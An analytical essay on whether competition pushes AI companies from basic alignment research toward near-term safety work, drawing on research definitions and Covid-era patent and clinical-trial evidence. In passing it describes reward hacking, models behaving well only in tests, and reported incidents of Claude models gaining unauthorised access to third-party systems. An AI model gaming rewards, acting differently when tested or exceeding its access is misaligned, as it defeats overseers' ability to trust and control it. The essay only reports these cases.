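# Do crises push AI labs from basic alignment research to near-term work? Evidence from pandemic patents and other shocks

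## Basic research, applied research and where alignment work falls

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The companies that build the largest AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, employ alignment researchers alongside the people who build and sell the models. Some of these researchers do basic alignment research, which is work toward general understanding that isn't tied to a current model or release. For example, they study how neural networks represent facts, or when a judge can supervise an AI system more capable than itself. Near-term safety work consists of testing, monitoring, safeguards and fixes to training for a model that the company has released or is about to release.

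Competition may push an AI company from basic research toward near-term work. A company that expects to lose customers to a competitor's launch needs its next model tested within weeks, while a theory of how networks compute can wait. Some evidence comes from a different kind of emergency, the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Innovation in times of Covid-19*, Heinrich and Yang (2022) found that United States patent applications grew in the first pandemic year in fields directly useful against Covid-19, but found no such effect in the fields that those fields draw on. They interpret the difference as applied research gaining at the expense of more basic research.

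Whether AI companies should expect the same depends, to begin with, on what "basic" means and on how much alignment work fits the word.

### The official definitions, and Stokes's objection

Statisticians take their definitions of research and development from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that people do mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and adds some, to make new products and processes or improve old ones.

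The OECD distinguishes basic from applied research mainly by the expected use of the results. In doubtful cases, it also considers how far off the application is and how many fields could use the findings. In computing, a study of the general properties of algorithms for large streams of data is basic research. A study of how spammers do business, with the aim of reducing spam, is applied research, and a start-up that turns researchers' code into marketing software is doing development. The same staff in one unit may well do all three, so the OECD recommends classifying projects rather than departments.

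The definition of basic research is also broader than it looks. The OECD separates "pure" basic research, pursued only to advance knowledge, from "oriented" basic research, pursued in the expectation that it will help with recognised or expected problems. Research on saving energy can count as oriented basic research if it has that general direction but no specific use. The United States uses the same wording in the *Glossary* of NCSES, the National Science Foundation's statistics centre, but the centre's business survey has a looser test. According to NCSES's *Definitions of Research and Development*, a company may report work as basic if it lacks "specific immediate commercial applications or uses", so a project that a firm fully expects to exploit in ten years would qualify.

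Donald Stokes, a professor of politics at Princeton, objected to the line between basic and applied research. In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes (1997) treated understanding and use as separate goals, so that a piece of research can have either or both. The physicist Niels Bohr sought understanding, while Thomas Edison sought use. Louis Pasteur laid the foundations of microbiology by working on practical problems, and Education Week (2003) quotes Stokes as saying that the mature Pasteur "never did a study that wasn't applied". Stokes called research with both goals use-inspired basic research.

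*RIP*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* on the basic/applied dichotomy, argues that he stopped too early. It objects that the labels depend on what a researcher intended, which is a poor guide to what the results lead to. The Bell Labs team that discovered the transistor effect, for example, had to invent a transistor to demonstrate it. The objection seems right about the history of science, but it matters less for what companies fund under pressure, because a manager choosing between two projects this quarter can judge them only by their expected uses.

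### Is safety research largely basic?

If almost all alignment research were basic research, a shift from basic to applied work would threaten nearly the whole field. The field's origins give some support to the idea that it is basic. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reasoned about machines that did not yet exist. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned their concerns into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

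But the field has a practical purpose. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. On that view, no safety project is pure basic research. Some can still be oriented basic research, since "less harm from AI" gives research a general direction, as "less energy" does. However, they sort the field into three groups, and only one consists of non-empirical work on possible harms. The other two cover understanding current systems and preventing harm from them.

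Surveys of papers suggest the same, though their categories differ from the OECD's. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports a mixture of theoretical work, mostly frameworks and recommendations, and applied work, mostly new algorithms and tests of them. Theoretical work of this kind may have an entirely practical aim, so its share is at best a rough upper bound on the share of basic research. The practical element is clearer within companies. Anthropic describes an alignment team that develops methods and datasets for training its assistant Claude, works on Claude's persona, and tests its models. But in Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, the Alignment Science team says that it works to prevent catastrophes from future systems, and that a central difficulty is finding concrete technical work that people can do today to help prevent them.

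So the premise is false as a general statement, and one has to go line by line.

The mathematical theory of agents is the clearest case of basic research. Researchers study what it would mean for any system, however it is built, to have goals, reason about itself or accept correction. The work isn't about any current model, and its results would apply very widely if they applied at all. The people who do it usually hope to make future AI safer, which makes it oriented rather than pure basic research. AI companies have had reasons unrelated to rivals for not pursuing it. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that there are too many possible systems and possible failures to explore "from the armchair alone", and that empirical work would be the most relevant. A company without agent theorists therefore hasn't necessarily pushed them out.

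Full reverse-engineering of neural networks is also basic research of Pasteur's kind. It is the most ambitious form of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network when it produces an output, and it aims to recover a human-readable algorithm from the network's numbers. In 2023 Anthropic described this as a "big, risky bet". The hope was that auditors could do something like a code review, finding the unsafe parts of a model or telling a model that behaves well from one that does so only in tests. This use is real but distant and general. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that universities might be particularly good places for such work, which fits the OECD's observation that basic research is usually done in higher education. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by contrast, commits the company to using interpretability findings in its assessments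 of Claude's behaviour, and a smaller project that supplies those findings for a particular model is near-term safety work, whichever team does it.

Scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, is harder to classify. In the best-known proposal, debate, one AI system defends its answer against challenges from another, often a copy of itself, and a person who could not have judged the answer directly decides which system won. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, that result then serves as the supervision the person could not otherwise give. Such work develops a new method for a predetermined objective, so it is applied research by the OECD's definition, although what a limited judge can verify in principle is a basic research question. Yet most of this applied work is not near-term as long as it is meant for future systems, and an oversight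 project can become urgent simply because models have improved.

Testing and monitoring released models is the work furthest from basic research. The OECD excludes routine tests from research and development, even if research staff perform them, and NCSES does the same unless the tests are an integral part of a research project. Similarly, drug trials that continue after approval count as research only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. Running a standard battery of questions on each new model would not count as research, just as taking the temperature every day does not. Developing a new method for catching deceptive answers would count, as would devising a new way to measure temperature. One borderline case is Anthropic's published assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. It resembles the OECD's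 example of a special investigation into a particular death, which counts as research, unlike a routine autopsy.

### How training from human feedback became a product

The remaining line of work, training from human feedback, has been in more than one category. It relies on the fact that, for many tasks, people can judge an answer more easily than they can write a good one. Raters compare a model's outputs, and the developer uses their preferences as a reward signal to train the model to produce more of what people prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues for the technique. It was applied research when it was new, because it offered a way to convey a goal that nobody could write down as a formula.

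A company that uses the same technique to turn a raw language model into an assistant for sale is doing development. If it then repeats a known procedure on the next version and learns nothing new about the procedure, the work may not count as research and development. These three stages differ mainly in the expected use of the work, since the method hardly changes.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* puts this kind of training under "alignment capabilities", its term for new algorithms that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. It uses "alignment science" for research into whether such algorithms really work and whether their success will extend to stronger models. It acknowledges that safety researchers disagreed about whether a technique with so much commercial value "really" was safety research, and gives two reasons for thinking it was. The first is that later methods depended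 on it, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training according to written principles. The second is that developers have a reason to invest in alignment if it makes models more valuable to people. Anthropic sells models and is not a neutral judge, but its first reason is a good one and agrees with the OECD's warning against imagining that knowledge flows only from basic research towards products. Still, the technique's usefulness to later research does not make the routine training of a commercial assistant basic research.

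The episode probably has a general cause. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique with a low "safety tax", meaning one that is simple to implement and barely reduces the model's general ability. It advises researchers to fit their methods into existing training pipelines. Competitive pressure would tend to strengthen this selection, since a company in a hurry can tolerate less of the tax. Alignment work can therefore move towards products because it succeeded, without anyone closing a basic research team. Counts of company papers that put all alignment work in a single category, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) does, would not show this shift.

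### Three questions for every case

Claims that a company has "cut safety" or "doubled down on safety" may refer to different quantities. *Research and/or Development?* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2024) separates the level of a firm's R&D spending from its composition, meaning how the firm divides the money among basic research, applied research and development. For alignment work, there are three separate questions: whether total effort falls, whether its share of the company's resources falls, and whether the work shifts from basic to near-term.

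The answers can differ, as two invented companies show.

| | Company A, before | Company A, after | Company B, before | Company B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Safety staff | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Safety staff as share of all staff | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Basic alignment researchers | 40 | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Basic researchers as share of safety staff | 40% | 20% | 40% | 15% |

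Company A has doubled its safety staff, but their share has halved, and the number of basic researchers is still forty. On the third question, the mix has moved towards near-term work although nobody has changed jobs, because all the new safety staff went there. This is a change in composition without crowding out, which would require basic work to fall because people or money moved elsewhere. Crowding out did happen at Company B, where twenty-five people moved from basic research to work on the next release while the safety total and share stayed the same.

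We can't tell from either company's figures what would have happened without a rival. Company A might have hired forty more basic researchers in a calmer market, and a before-and-after count would not show that shortfall. Estimating it requires a comparison, such as with a similar company under less pressure.

### What a prediction would need

Findings from the pandemic or any other crisis apply to an AI company only if it faces a similar shock. Covid-19 arrived from outside and within weeks, and governments paid for much of the response. Competition among AI companies has no agreed starting date, and each company's releases add to the pressure on the others. The most directly useful research in a pandemic is on the disease, while in a race between AI companies it is research that makes models more capable. Near-term safety work is useful in that race to the extent that a release depends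 on it. Safety work as a whole might therefore lose ground to capabilities research, and basic alignment research might also lose ground to near-term safety work.

The mechanism must also be the same. "Crisis" covers scarce money, closed laboratories, sudden demand and fear of a rival, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect. Mezzanotti and Simcoe illustrate this with a small model. A firm spends R on research and D on development, and each period adds R^α × D^γ to its stock of knowledge, where α and γ measure how strongly knowledge responds to each kind of spending. The best steady ratio of R to D is then α/γ. If the cost of both rises equally, the firm spends less on each but keeps the same ratio, so a shift towards development needs some further cause, such as research being easier to cut or development being necessary to keep up with rivals. In the model, a shock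 can also shift spending towards research. A firm that learns it will earn nothing next period should postpone development that would have paid off then, but may continue research that takes two periods to mature. The pandemic pattern is a guide to AI companies only if it arose because people and money moved to urgent work, rather than because laboratories closed.

Finally, the measures must be comparable. Patents follow development more closely than research, as Mezzanotti and Simcoe show, and basic results tend to go into journals, so patent counts can miss much of this work. Headcounts and budgets better reflect what a company chose to do, but outsiders seldom see them in detail. Papers are easier to count, but they are also a biased measure. In 2023 Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research, so safety would have accounted for a larger share of its papers than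 of its staff.

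## United States patent applications in the first year of the pandemic

Heinrich and Yang chose patent applications because they give an early and nearly complete view of new technology. Applying costs money and requires the inventor to disclose the details, so anyone who files probably believes the invention is new and will earn money. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes most applications within 18 months of filing, whether or not it later grants a patent.

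Heinrich and Yang defined the first pandemic year as April 2020 to March 2021 and compared it with the twelve months before. Older applications had had more time to be published, so to make the years comparable, they counted only applications that the patent office published within 555 days of filing (18 months plus a week). This left 2,079,876 applications from April 2014 to March 2021 and excluded almost a quarter of published applications. The total number of applications fell slightly in the first pandemic year, after years of growth.

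The comparison of technologies uses the 667 subclasses of the Cooperative Patent Classification, which the American and European patent offices share. Each subclass covers a field such as peptides, semiconductor devices or locks. An application with codes in two subclasses counts as half an application in each.

### Direct relevance

A field's direct relevance is the share of its applications that mention the disease. Heinrich and Yang searched the full text of every application for "Covid-19", "SARS-CoV-2" and similar names, or for "pandemic" together with "coronavirus" or "Covid". The field for the therapeutic activity of chemical compounds had the highest share, 0.605%, followed by life-saving devices at 0.370% and outerwear and protective garments at 0.326%. The shares then drop quickly, to 0.026% for domestic cleaning, the fiftieth field on the list. The last few places also include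 cigars, luggage and locks.

A full-text search picks up many patents that have little to do with the virus. The USPTO's *Diagnosing COVID-19* (2023), a study of patents on tests for the disease, compared such a search with a narrower one that used only titles and summaries written by a data company. Patent examiners checked a random sample of the results and judged 67.5% of the filings from the narrow search to be real Covid-19 diagnostics, against 46.2% of those from the full-text search. Among all Covid-19 filings, the full-text search also returned a board game about the pandemic. But it found 86% of the applications that the office had accepted for fast-track Covid-19 examination, while the narrow search found only 53.7%.

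Heinrich and Yang's direct measure includes applications that name Covid-19 only as one of many diseases an invention might help with. They acknowledge that their keywords also miss some inventions that were relevant to managing the pandemic. Software for remote work, for example, might not mention a virus.

### Indirect relevance, with a worked example

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, and Heinrich and Yang used these citations to find the fields that the Covid-19 fields build on. Let dᵢ be the direct relevance of field i, and let cᵢⱼ be the share of field i's citations that go to field j. The indirect relevance of field j is the sum of dᵢ × cᵢⱼ over all fields i.

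Three invented fields show how this works.

| Citing field | Direct relevance | Citations to medicines | Citations to testing | Citations to computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 0.6% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Testing | 0.3% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Computing | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| **Resulting indirect relevance** | | **0.42%** | **0.33%** | **0.15%** |

Computing's score is 0.6% × 0.10 + 0.3% × 0.30 + 0% × 0.90, or 0.15%, although none of its own applications mention Covid-19. The measure is meant to reveal this kind of hidden support. But medicines, the most directly relevant field, also scores highest for indirect relevance, because its patents mostly cite one another. The same thing happens in the real data, where nine fields, including peptides and medical preparations, are in the top fifty on both measures.

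The formula also doesn't adjust for a field's size. If the classification split computing into two equal fields, each would receive about half the citations and so about half the score. Large, general-purpose fields therefore rank high. In Heinrich and Yang's list, digital data processing ranks second and semiconductor devices fourth, while the first and third categories are for subjects from the former US classification. The top fifty also include typewriters and printing mechanisms, earth drilling, and vehicle fittings.

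### The regression

Heinrich and Yang then asked whether either kind of relevance predicted a field's growth in the pandemic year. Their equation is:

growth = b₀ + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × past growth + b₃ × direct relevance + b₄ × indirect relevance + section effect + error

A field's size is the number of applications it received before the pandemic, and past growth is usually growth in the preceding year. The section effect accounts for differences among the nine sections of the patent classification, such as chemistry or electricity. The seven fitted versions of the model use different combinations of these terms, and only two include indirect relevance. Each field counts as one observation, regardless of how many applications it receives.

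Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit such an equation, picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors. An error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so a few fields with extreme growth can determine the result. The data included such fields, and the kurtosis of the errors, a measure of how common extreme values are, was between 35 and 38, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Heinrich and Yang judged the ordinary fit "most likely invalid and possibly misleading". They preferred a robust method developed by the statistician Peter Huber, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size.

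The outliers are a good reason to prefer the robust fit, although with more than 600 fields, non-normal errors alone would not rule out least squares. The choice matters little for the direct result, which is positive and statistically significant in all seven versions under either method, but it matters more for the indirect result. With every control included, least squares gives an indirect coefficient of 87.9, which is weak evidence (p = 0.095) that supporting fields grew faster than others. The robust estimate is 18.9, and the true value could easily be zero.

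The main robust estimates are as follows. The last column gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated as 1.96 standard errors either side.

| Coefficient | Other variables in the equation | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct relevance | Size, past growth, section | 70.6 | 14.9 | 41 to 100 |
| Indirect relevance | Size, direct relevance | −38.5 | 29.1 | −96 to 18 |
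| Indirect relevance | Size, past growth, section, direct relevance | 18.9 | 30.7 | −41 to 79 |

### How large was the direct effect?

Heinrich and Yang read the coefficient of 70.6 to mean that a field with one percentage point more Covid-19 applications grew by an extra 0.7 percentage points. That does not seem to follow from their numbers. The equation expresses growth as a fraction, so a 7% fall is −0.07. If the share of Covid-19 applications is also a fraction, one percentage point is 0.01, and 70.6 × 0.01 is 0.706, or 70.6 percentage points of growth rather than 0.7.

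The list of shares provides a check on Heinrich and Yang's reading, under which even the most relevant field, at 0.605%, would have gained less than half a point from its relevance. Yet in a second set of regressions, where they replaced the shares with a yes/no variable for the fifty most relevant fields, those fields grew about 14 points faster than the rest. The shares of these fifty fields average 0.13%, and 0.0013 × 70.6 is about 0.09, or 9 points, which is at least similar in size to 14. The factor of a hundred also affects the abstract, where Heinrich and Yang describe the effect as of the same order of magnitude as the share of patents that mention Covid-19, when it appears to be much larger.

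The yes/no version is easier to interpret and avoids the problem. Its simplest form gives an expected fall of 7.62% in the first pandemic year for a field outside the top fifty, and expected growth of 6.34% for a Covid-19 field, meaning one in the top fifty. The difference is 13.96 points.

However, applications that mention Covid-19 can explain only a little of that gap. If they are 0.13% of a field's applications, removing them all would lower its growth by about a tenth of a percentage point. Heinrich and Yang do not state which years the shares cover. If they pooled all seven years, nearly all the mentions would fall in the last year, and the figure might be closer to one point, which is still far short of the fourteen-point gap. The USPTO study also suggests that the numbers were small, since Covid-19 tests peaked at about 2.6% of the diagnostic filings that the office was publishing.

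The rest has at least two possible explanations. Much of the pandemic work may never have named the virus, as with a new ventilator valve or a general method for detecting viral genes. Or the direct measure may mostly pick out medicine and biology, which were growing anyway. *Resilience and Ingenuity* (Fink, Ménière and colleagues, 2022), a collection of studies by economists and patent offices, partly supports the second explanation. It concludes that the crisis amplified existing trends, with health and digital patents already rising before 2020 and mechanical engineering in relative decline.

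Heinrich and Yang control for past growth, which should remove some of this. Their evidence on earlier trends is mixed. The ordinary correlation between direct relevance and average growth over the five years before the pandemic is 0.42, but the correlation between the fields' ranks, which a few extreme fields cannot dominate, is −0.07. Rerunning the regression on an earlier year would be a more convincing test, but they do not report doing this. If a field's Covid-19 score also predicted its growth in 2018, before the virus existed, the coefficient would be measuring something other than the pandemic.

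### "At the expense of more basic research"

The comparison with AI companies depends more on what Heinrich and Yang infer from the indirect effect than on the direct effect. Following the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, they expected a crisis to favour applications over basic research. They found no indirect effect. In the paper's abstract, they take this to indicate "a focus on applied research at the expense of more basic research", and they conclude that more basic fields suffered.

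The fields that Covid-19 patents cite heavily did about as well as the fields they seldom cite. If researchers and money had moved out of the supporting fields to work on vaccines and tests, those fields should have done worse than, say, textiles or locks, and the indirect coefficient should have been negative. It is negative in one version and positive in the other, and neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. In the yes/no version, the fifty most indirectly relevant fields grew 0.5 or 2.4 points faster than comparable fields, depending on the controls, with a standard error of about 3 points.

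These results also don't show that the supporting fields were unharmed, because the estimate is too imprecise to settle whether basic research suffered. At digital data processing's indirect relevance of 0.296%, the version with all the controls is compatible with anything from 12 points less growth to 23 points more. Two effects could also have cancelled out, for instance if some chemists left general work for vaccine projects while demand for vaccines brought new money into the chemistry behind them.

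The directly relevant fields grew while most others shrank, so their share of all applications rose, and the shares of both supporting and unrelated fields fell relative to theirs. This resembles the hypothetical Company A, where basic researchers lost share although none of them changed jobs. Patent counts by field can't establish crowding out because they don't show who changed fields.

The study of Covid-19 tests offers some evidence that part of the growth came from new organisations. Small companies, universities and other applicants entitled to reduced fees filed nearly 71% of the applications, whereas such applicants received less than 24% of all US patents in 2022. The largest filer, Detect Inc., was a start-up founded in March 2020. Its staff presumably left other work to join, but a start-up hiring with new venture capital is a different case from an established laboratory closing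 a basic research group.

Heinrich and Yang name organic chemistry, computing and electric communication as supporting fields that suffered. Organic chemistry is an odd example, since four of its fields, including peptides, are among the fifty most directly relevant. Heinrich and Yang's own regressions show no special weakness in computing, which belongs to the physics section, or in communication, which belongs to the electricity section. With direct relevance, size and past growth held constant, fields in these sections grew one or two points more slowly than those in "human necessities", the section that includes medicine, a difference well within the margin of error. Mechanical engineering fields grew about seven points more slowly.

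Other evidence conflicts more directly with the claim about computing. In the American chapter of the collection by Fink and colleagues, Walter Park and three economists at the patent office counted applications from inventors based in the United States in digital, health and traditional technologies. Digital and health applications rose soon after the first shock and were above their pre-pandemic levels by the second quarter of 2021, while traditional technologies remained below theirs. Heinrich and Yang counted applicants from all countries and used a different publication rule, so both results could be correct. But the decline in computing they found does not appear among American inventors, so it is poor evidence that American laboratories gave up basic research to work on the pandemic.

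Total research effort, measured by spending, did not fall either. NCSES's *Trends in U.S. R&D Performance* puts American spending on research and development at $665.6 billion in 2019 and $716.9 billion in 2020, up almost 8% before adjusting for inflation. Companies increased their spending by 9%. Park and his co-authors studied 652 leading patenting companies, which did more than four-fifths of private American research and development. The companies' research spending rose from 7.5% of sales at the end of 2019 to 8.5% in the second quarter of 2020, then returned to 7.6% by the end of the year. Part of that rise may reflect lower sales. But their investment in buildings and equipment varied far more, which suggests that managers protected research when they cut other spending.

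Universities, which do much of the country's basic research, increased their spending by only about 3% in 2020, so their share of the total slipped from 11.7% to 11.3%. This is a small shift in the direction that Heinrich and Yang describe. But universities also do applied research, and companies' spending had been growing for reasons unrelated to the virus. NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* is a much better place to start than patents for a question about the mix of research and development, because it divides spending into basic research, applied research and development, with figures back to 1953.

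### What patents leave out

Patent counts are a poor measure of basic research, partly because American law requires a patented invention to have a "specific and substantial" use. The USPTO's *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* do not count basic research into a product's own properties, or into the mechanisms in which a material is involved, as such a use. In *In re Fisher* (2005), a federal court refused a patent on five short gene sequences from maize. Scientists could use the sequences to study the underlying genes, but the applicant had not identified what those genes did. The court required a benefit that was already available and did not need further research to identify.

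The rule allows patents on some tools that scientists use. Gas chromatographs and screening tests are patentable because they are immediately useful for analysing compounds. Basic research can also lead to a patentable device, as it did with the transistor. Patents therefore record some results of basic research, but mainly once someone has found a use for them.

Trajtenberg, Henderson and Jaffe (1992), in *Ivory Tower Versus Corporate Lab*, explain that Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism could not have been patented because they are ideas rather than a device, and that a marginally better mousetrap is too obvious to patent. Patentable inventions fall between these extremes, in a range of unknown width. Many of them never reach the patent office, since firms may prefer secrecy. A review of the evidence by mattsclancy, *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, concludes that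 inventors patent only a minority of inventions and that the proportion varies greatly by sector.

Trajtenberg and his co-authors nevertheless thought that citations could be used to measure how basic a patented invention was. They distinguished research that is basic because of the questions it addresses from results that are basic because later inventions build on them. To measure how basic a result was, they looked at the later patents that cited the invention. They checked their measures by comparing university patents with company patents, assuming that university work is generally more basic, and many of the measures showed the expected difference.

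This is probably the best defence of Heinrich and Yang's method. A field that many others cite is a stepping stone, and therefore basic in the sense that applies to results. But they did not check their measure against anything like the university comparison, and the example of typewriters suggests that it needed such a check. They describe the fields on their indirect list as associated with "basic technologies", which fairly describes semiconductors and digital data processing, but a basic technology is not the same thing as basic research. Most patents on semiconductors describe improvements for particular products, even if medical instruments later depend on them. The OECD's definition also depends on what use, if any, the original researchers had in view, and a citation from a later patent cannot show that.

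The citation matrix also covers only citations from patents to other patents. Much of the science behind the vaccines appeared in journals, and when a vaccine patent cites a virology paper, the citation adds nothing to any field's indirect score.

Patent data would capture almost no basic alignment research. A theorem about how agents reason, or an account of how a network represents facts, lacks the immediate use that the patent office requires. Using papers instead of patents would not be enough to fix the indirect measure. If we ranked AI research by how often safety reports for new models cited it, standard benchmarks and training methods might well come first, much as digital data processing did here.

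### One year of filings

Even a perfect patent measure would probably have missed a fall in basic research in 2020, because research takes time to produce applications. Many of the applications that companies filed in the summer of 2020 must have come from projects that began before the pandemic. Fink and colleagues point to a continued interest in commercialising inventions "already in the pipeline". If laboratories abandoned long-term projects that spring, the drop in applications would appear in 2023 or 2025. A project to develop a test for the virus, by contrast, could produce an application within weeks. A one-year window therefore favours quick work over slow work, however researchers divided their time.

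The first year of the pandemic also covers the height of the response. The number of published patent applications on Covid-19 tests rose from 18 in the first quarter of 2021 to 167 in the fourth. Applications published in that fourth quarter were filed from about April to June 2020. By the first quarter of 2023, the number had fallen to 80. Because the shift faded so soon, it may have done little lasting harm to other research. Heinrich and Yang ask whether basic research would regain its earlier pace, but leave the question to later data.

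Heinrich and Yang also caution that they assume Covid-19 was the only major event of the year and caused essentially every change in it. A field might have shrunk because its scientists switched to vaccines, its laboratories were closed, or its customers stopped buying, and the regression would not distinguish between these causes. They also warn that a patent may describe a minor change or an idea that would never work, since the patent office does not check feasibility.

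The study has had little outside scrutiny. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists Heinrich and Yang's paper only in working-paper series, and there is no sign of a journal version or a replication. Replicating it would not be difficult, because the code is public and patent applications from the following years have now been published. A replication could correct the units, apply the same Covid-19 scores to growth in 2018 and 2019, and track the supporting fields for several years after March 2021.

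## Remote-work patents, clinical trials and scientists who changed topic

Economists have now tracked patents on remote work for five years. Heinrich and Yang's keywords could miss these patents. Other researchers have counted clinical trials, which respond faster than patents and show more directly whether work on one disease replaced work on others.

### Five years of remote-work patents

Davis, Bloom and Codreanu (2026), in *Demand-Driven Technical Change*, searched about 5.6 million United States patent applications filed between January 2010 and July 2025. They classed an application as supporting remote work if its title, abstract, claims or the first 5,000 characters of its description contained at least one of 49 terms, such as "video conferencing", "telework" or "hybrid work". The share of applications supporting remote work rose from 0.42% in 2019 to about 0.72% in 2023. The paper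 reports this as a rise of almost two thirds, and NBER's summary, *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Innovation in Remote Work Technologies* (2026), gives about 60%, although the rounded shares imply about 70%. In mid-2025 the share was still more than 50% above its earlier level.

These percentages exaggerate the rise because 2019 was a low year. The chart in the NBER summary shows the share drifting down from between 0.4% and 0.6% in the early 2010s to about 0.38% just before the pandemic. The share has averaged 0.7% since March 2020, which is 40% above the 2010 to 2019 average of about 0.5%. That is still a clear break, and it appears whichever part of the application one searches.

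An earlier version of the study found the jump in the first months of the pandemic but could not establish whether firms had hurried to file nearly finished inventions or had set their inventors to work on new problems. A rush to file would have used up the stock of nearly finished inventions, and the share should then have returned to its old level by 2022 or 2023. It didn't, so Davis and colleagues conclude that companies redirected their work. Heinrich and Yang's result covers only a single year, so either explanation could fit it.

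The shift probably lasted because demand for remote work lasted. Since 2023 Americans have worked between 25% and 30% of full paid days at home, about four times the share before the pandemic. By contrast, demand for Covid-19 tests collapsed, and by early 2023 filings on them had fallen by more than half from their peak. If that comparison is a fair guide, research at a company under continuous pressure from rivals is unlikely to return to its old mix by itself.

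Companies account for the rise. The remote-work share of their patent filings rose from roughly 0.5% to 0.8%, with the largest increase at Zoom, while the share at universities did not visibly change. Davis and his co-authors take this as support for the theory of directed technical change, which holds that inventors work on whatever has the largest market. A bigger market for video calls means more profit for Zoom but gives a university department little reason to change its plans.

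These results are weak evidence about basic research. The 49 terms describe uses, so the search finds work that already has an intended use, and the data don't separate basic from applied work among the other applications. The flat line for universities could mean that academics kept doing basic research, or only that universities seldom patent conferencing products. Three tenths of a percentage point is also only about 1,100 of some 360,000 applications a year, too few to cause a visible drop elsewhere even if each one had displaced another invention. Companies also didn't have to take engineers off other projects to get the technology, since many bought it. Verizon paid almost $500 million for the video-conferencing firm BlueJeans in April 2020, and Salesforce agreed that December to pay $27.7 billion for Slack.

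Davis and his co-authors admit that a keyword search can't distinguish new inventions from new wording. After 2020, a patent lawyer had good reason to mention hybrid work even in an application for a microphone. The gains are largest in fields where one would expect real demand, such as speech recognition, where the share rose from 4.6% to 8.3%, but remote-work terms also fit most easily into applications in those fields.

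### Did Covid-19 trials replace other trials?

Crowding out is easier to study in medicine, where trials compete for doctors, patients and money. Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation?*, counted new phase 1 to 3 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry with entries from 209 countries. In these phases, researchers first test a treatment's safety and dose and then whether it works. They started about 300 such trials a month from 2015 to 2019, with little variation, and more than 450 a month in the second quarter of 2020. Covid-19 trials made up 13% of new trials in March, close to half in April and about a quarter in December.

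There were 38% more new clinical trials in 2020 than in 2019. The 2019 total was slightly above 3,500, so the increase was about 1,350 trials. There were 1,433 new trials for Covid-19, so nearly all of them added to the total instead of replacing other trials. In a short article for IZA World of Labor, a labour economics website, Agarwal and Gaule put the fall in other trials at less than 2%.

The annual total is the most favourable way to state the result, because it hides a bad spring and summer. In their journal article, Agarwal and Gaule estimate that trials for other diseases ran about 10% below normal in the second and third quarters of 2020 and had recovered by the fourth. Medical researchers who used the same registry reported worse figures. Nishiwaki and Ando (2021), in *COVID-19 Pandemic and Trends in Clinical Trials*, compared each month of 2020 with the same month of 2019 and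 found an average fall of 7.5% in other trials, with a low of 57.3% in April. Unger and Xiao (2021), in *The COVID-19 pandemic and new clinical trial activations*, studied cancer, heart disease and mental health. They found that from February to May 2020, new studies based in the United States ran at 57% of the number expected without the pandemic, and studies elsewhere at 77%. These results are compatible with Agarwal and Gaule's, since they cover the worst months or give them more weight, and Unger and Xiao also included observational studies.

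Counts of new trials also leave out trials that stopped. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Non-COVID-19 Clinical Trials* reports that significantly more trials for diseases other than COVID-19 stopped during the pandemic than in earlier years. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* cites a count of 1,200 trials suspended by July 2020.

Even so, Covid-19 research did not necessarily crowd out other trials. A hospital might have stopped recruiting heart patients because they could not safely visit, not because its staff had moved to Covid-19 work. The timing suggests that closures caused most of the fall. In December, Covid-19 still made up a quarter of all new trials, yet trials for other diseases were back to normal. They should have stayed low if the pandemic work had been taking their staff and money.

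*Collateral damage* uses publication rates to test the expectation that moving money, equipment and people to Covid-19 would hurt research on other serious diseases more than research outside medicine. Rates fell for some topics in both groups, and the declines were not concentrated in medicine. The study suggests that lockdowns were a more likely cause than the shift of resources. It notes that the US National Institutes of Health received supplementary money for Covid-19 research, so it did not have to take the money from other diseases.

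Clinical journals provide one clear case of displacement. Shan and colleagues, cited in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, found that leading clinical journals published fewer articles on other subjects as they published more on Covid-19. A journal has room for a limited number of articles, at least in the short run, so the additional Covid-19 articles left less room for others.

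### Who enlarged the total?

Clinical trials did not have that limit, mainly because governments and public institutions lifted it. Universities, hospitals and other public bodies ran about 70% of Covid-19 trials, compared with around 60% of all trials in 2019. After allowing for size and experience, Agarwal and Gaule (2021), the discussion-paper version of the study, found public organisations about ten percentage points more likely than firms to start a Covid-19 trial. A publicly funded British university laboratory set up one of the most important trials in March 2020. By June it had recruited more than 11,500 patients in over 175 hospitals. It had also shown that dexamethasone, a steroid, cut deaths by up to a third among patients on ventilators, a result that nobody stood to make much money from.

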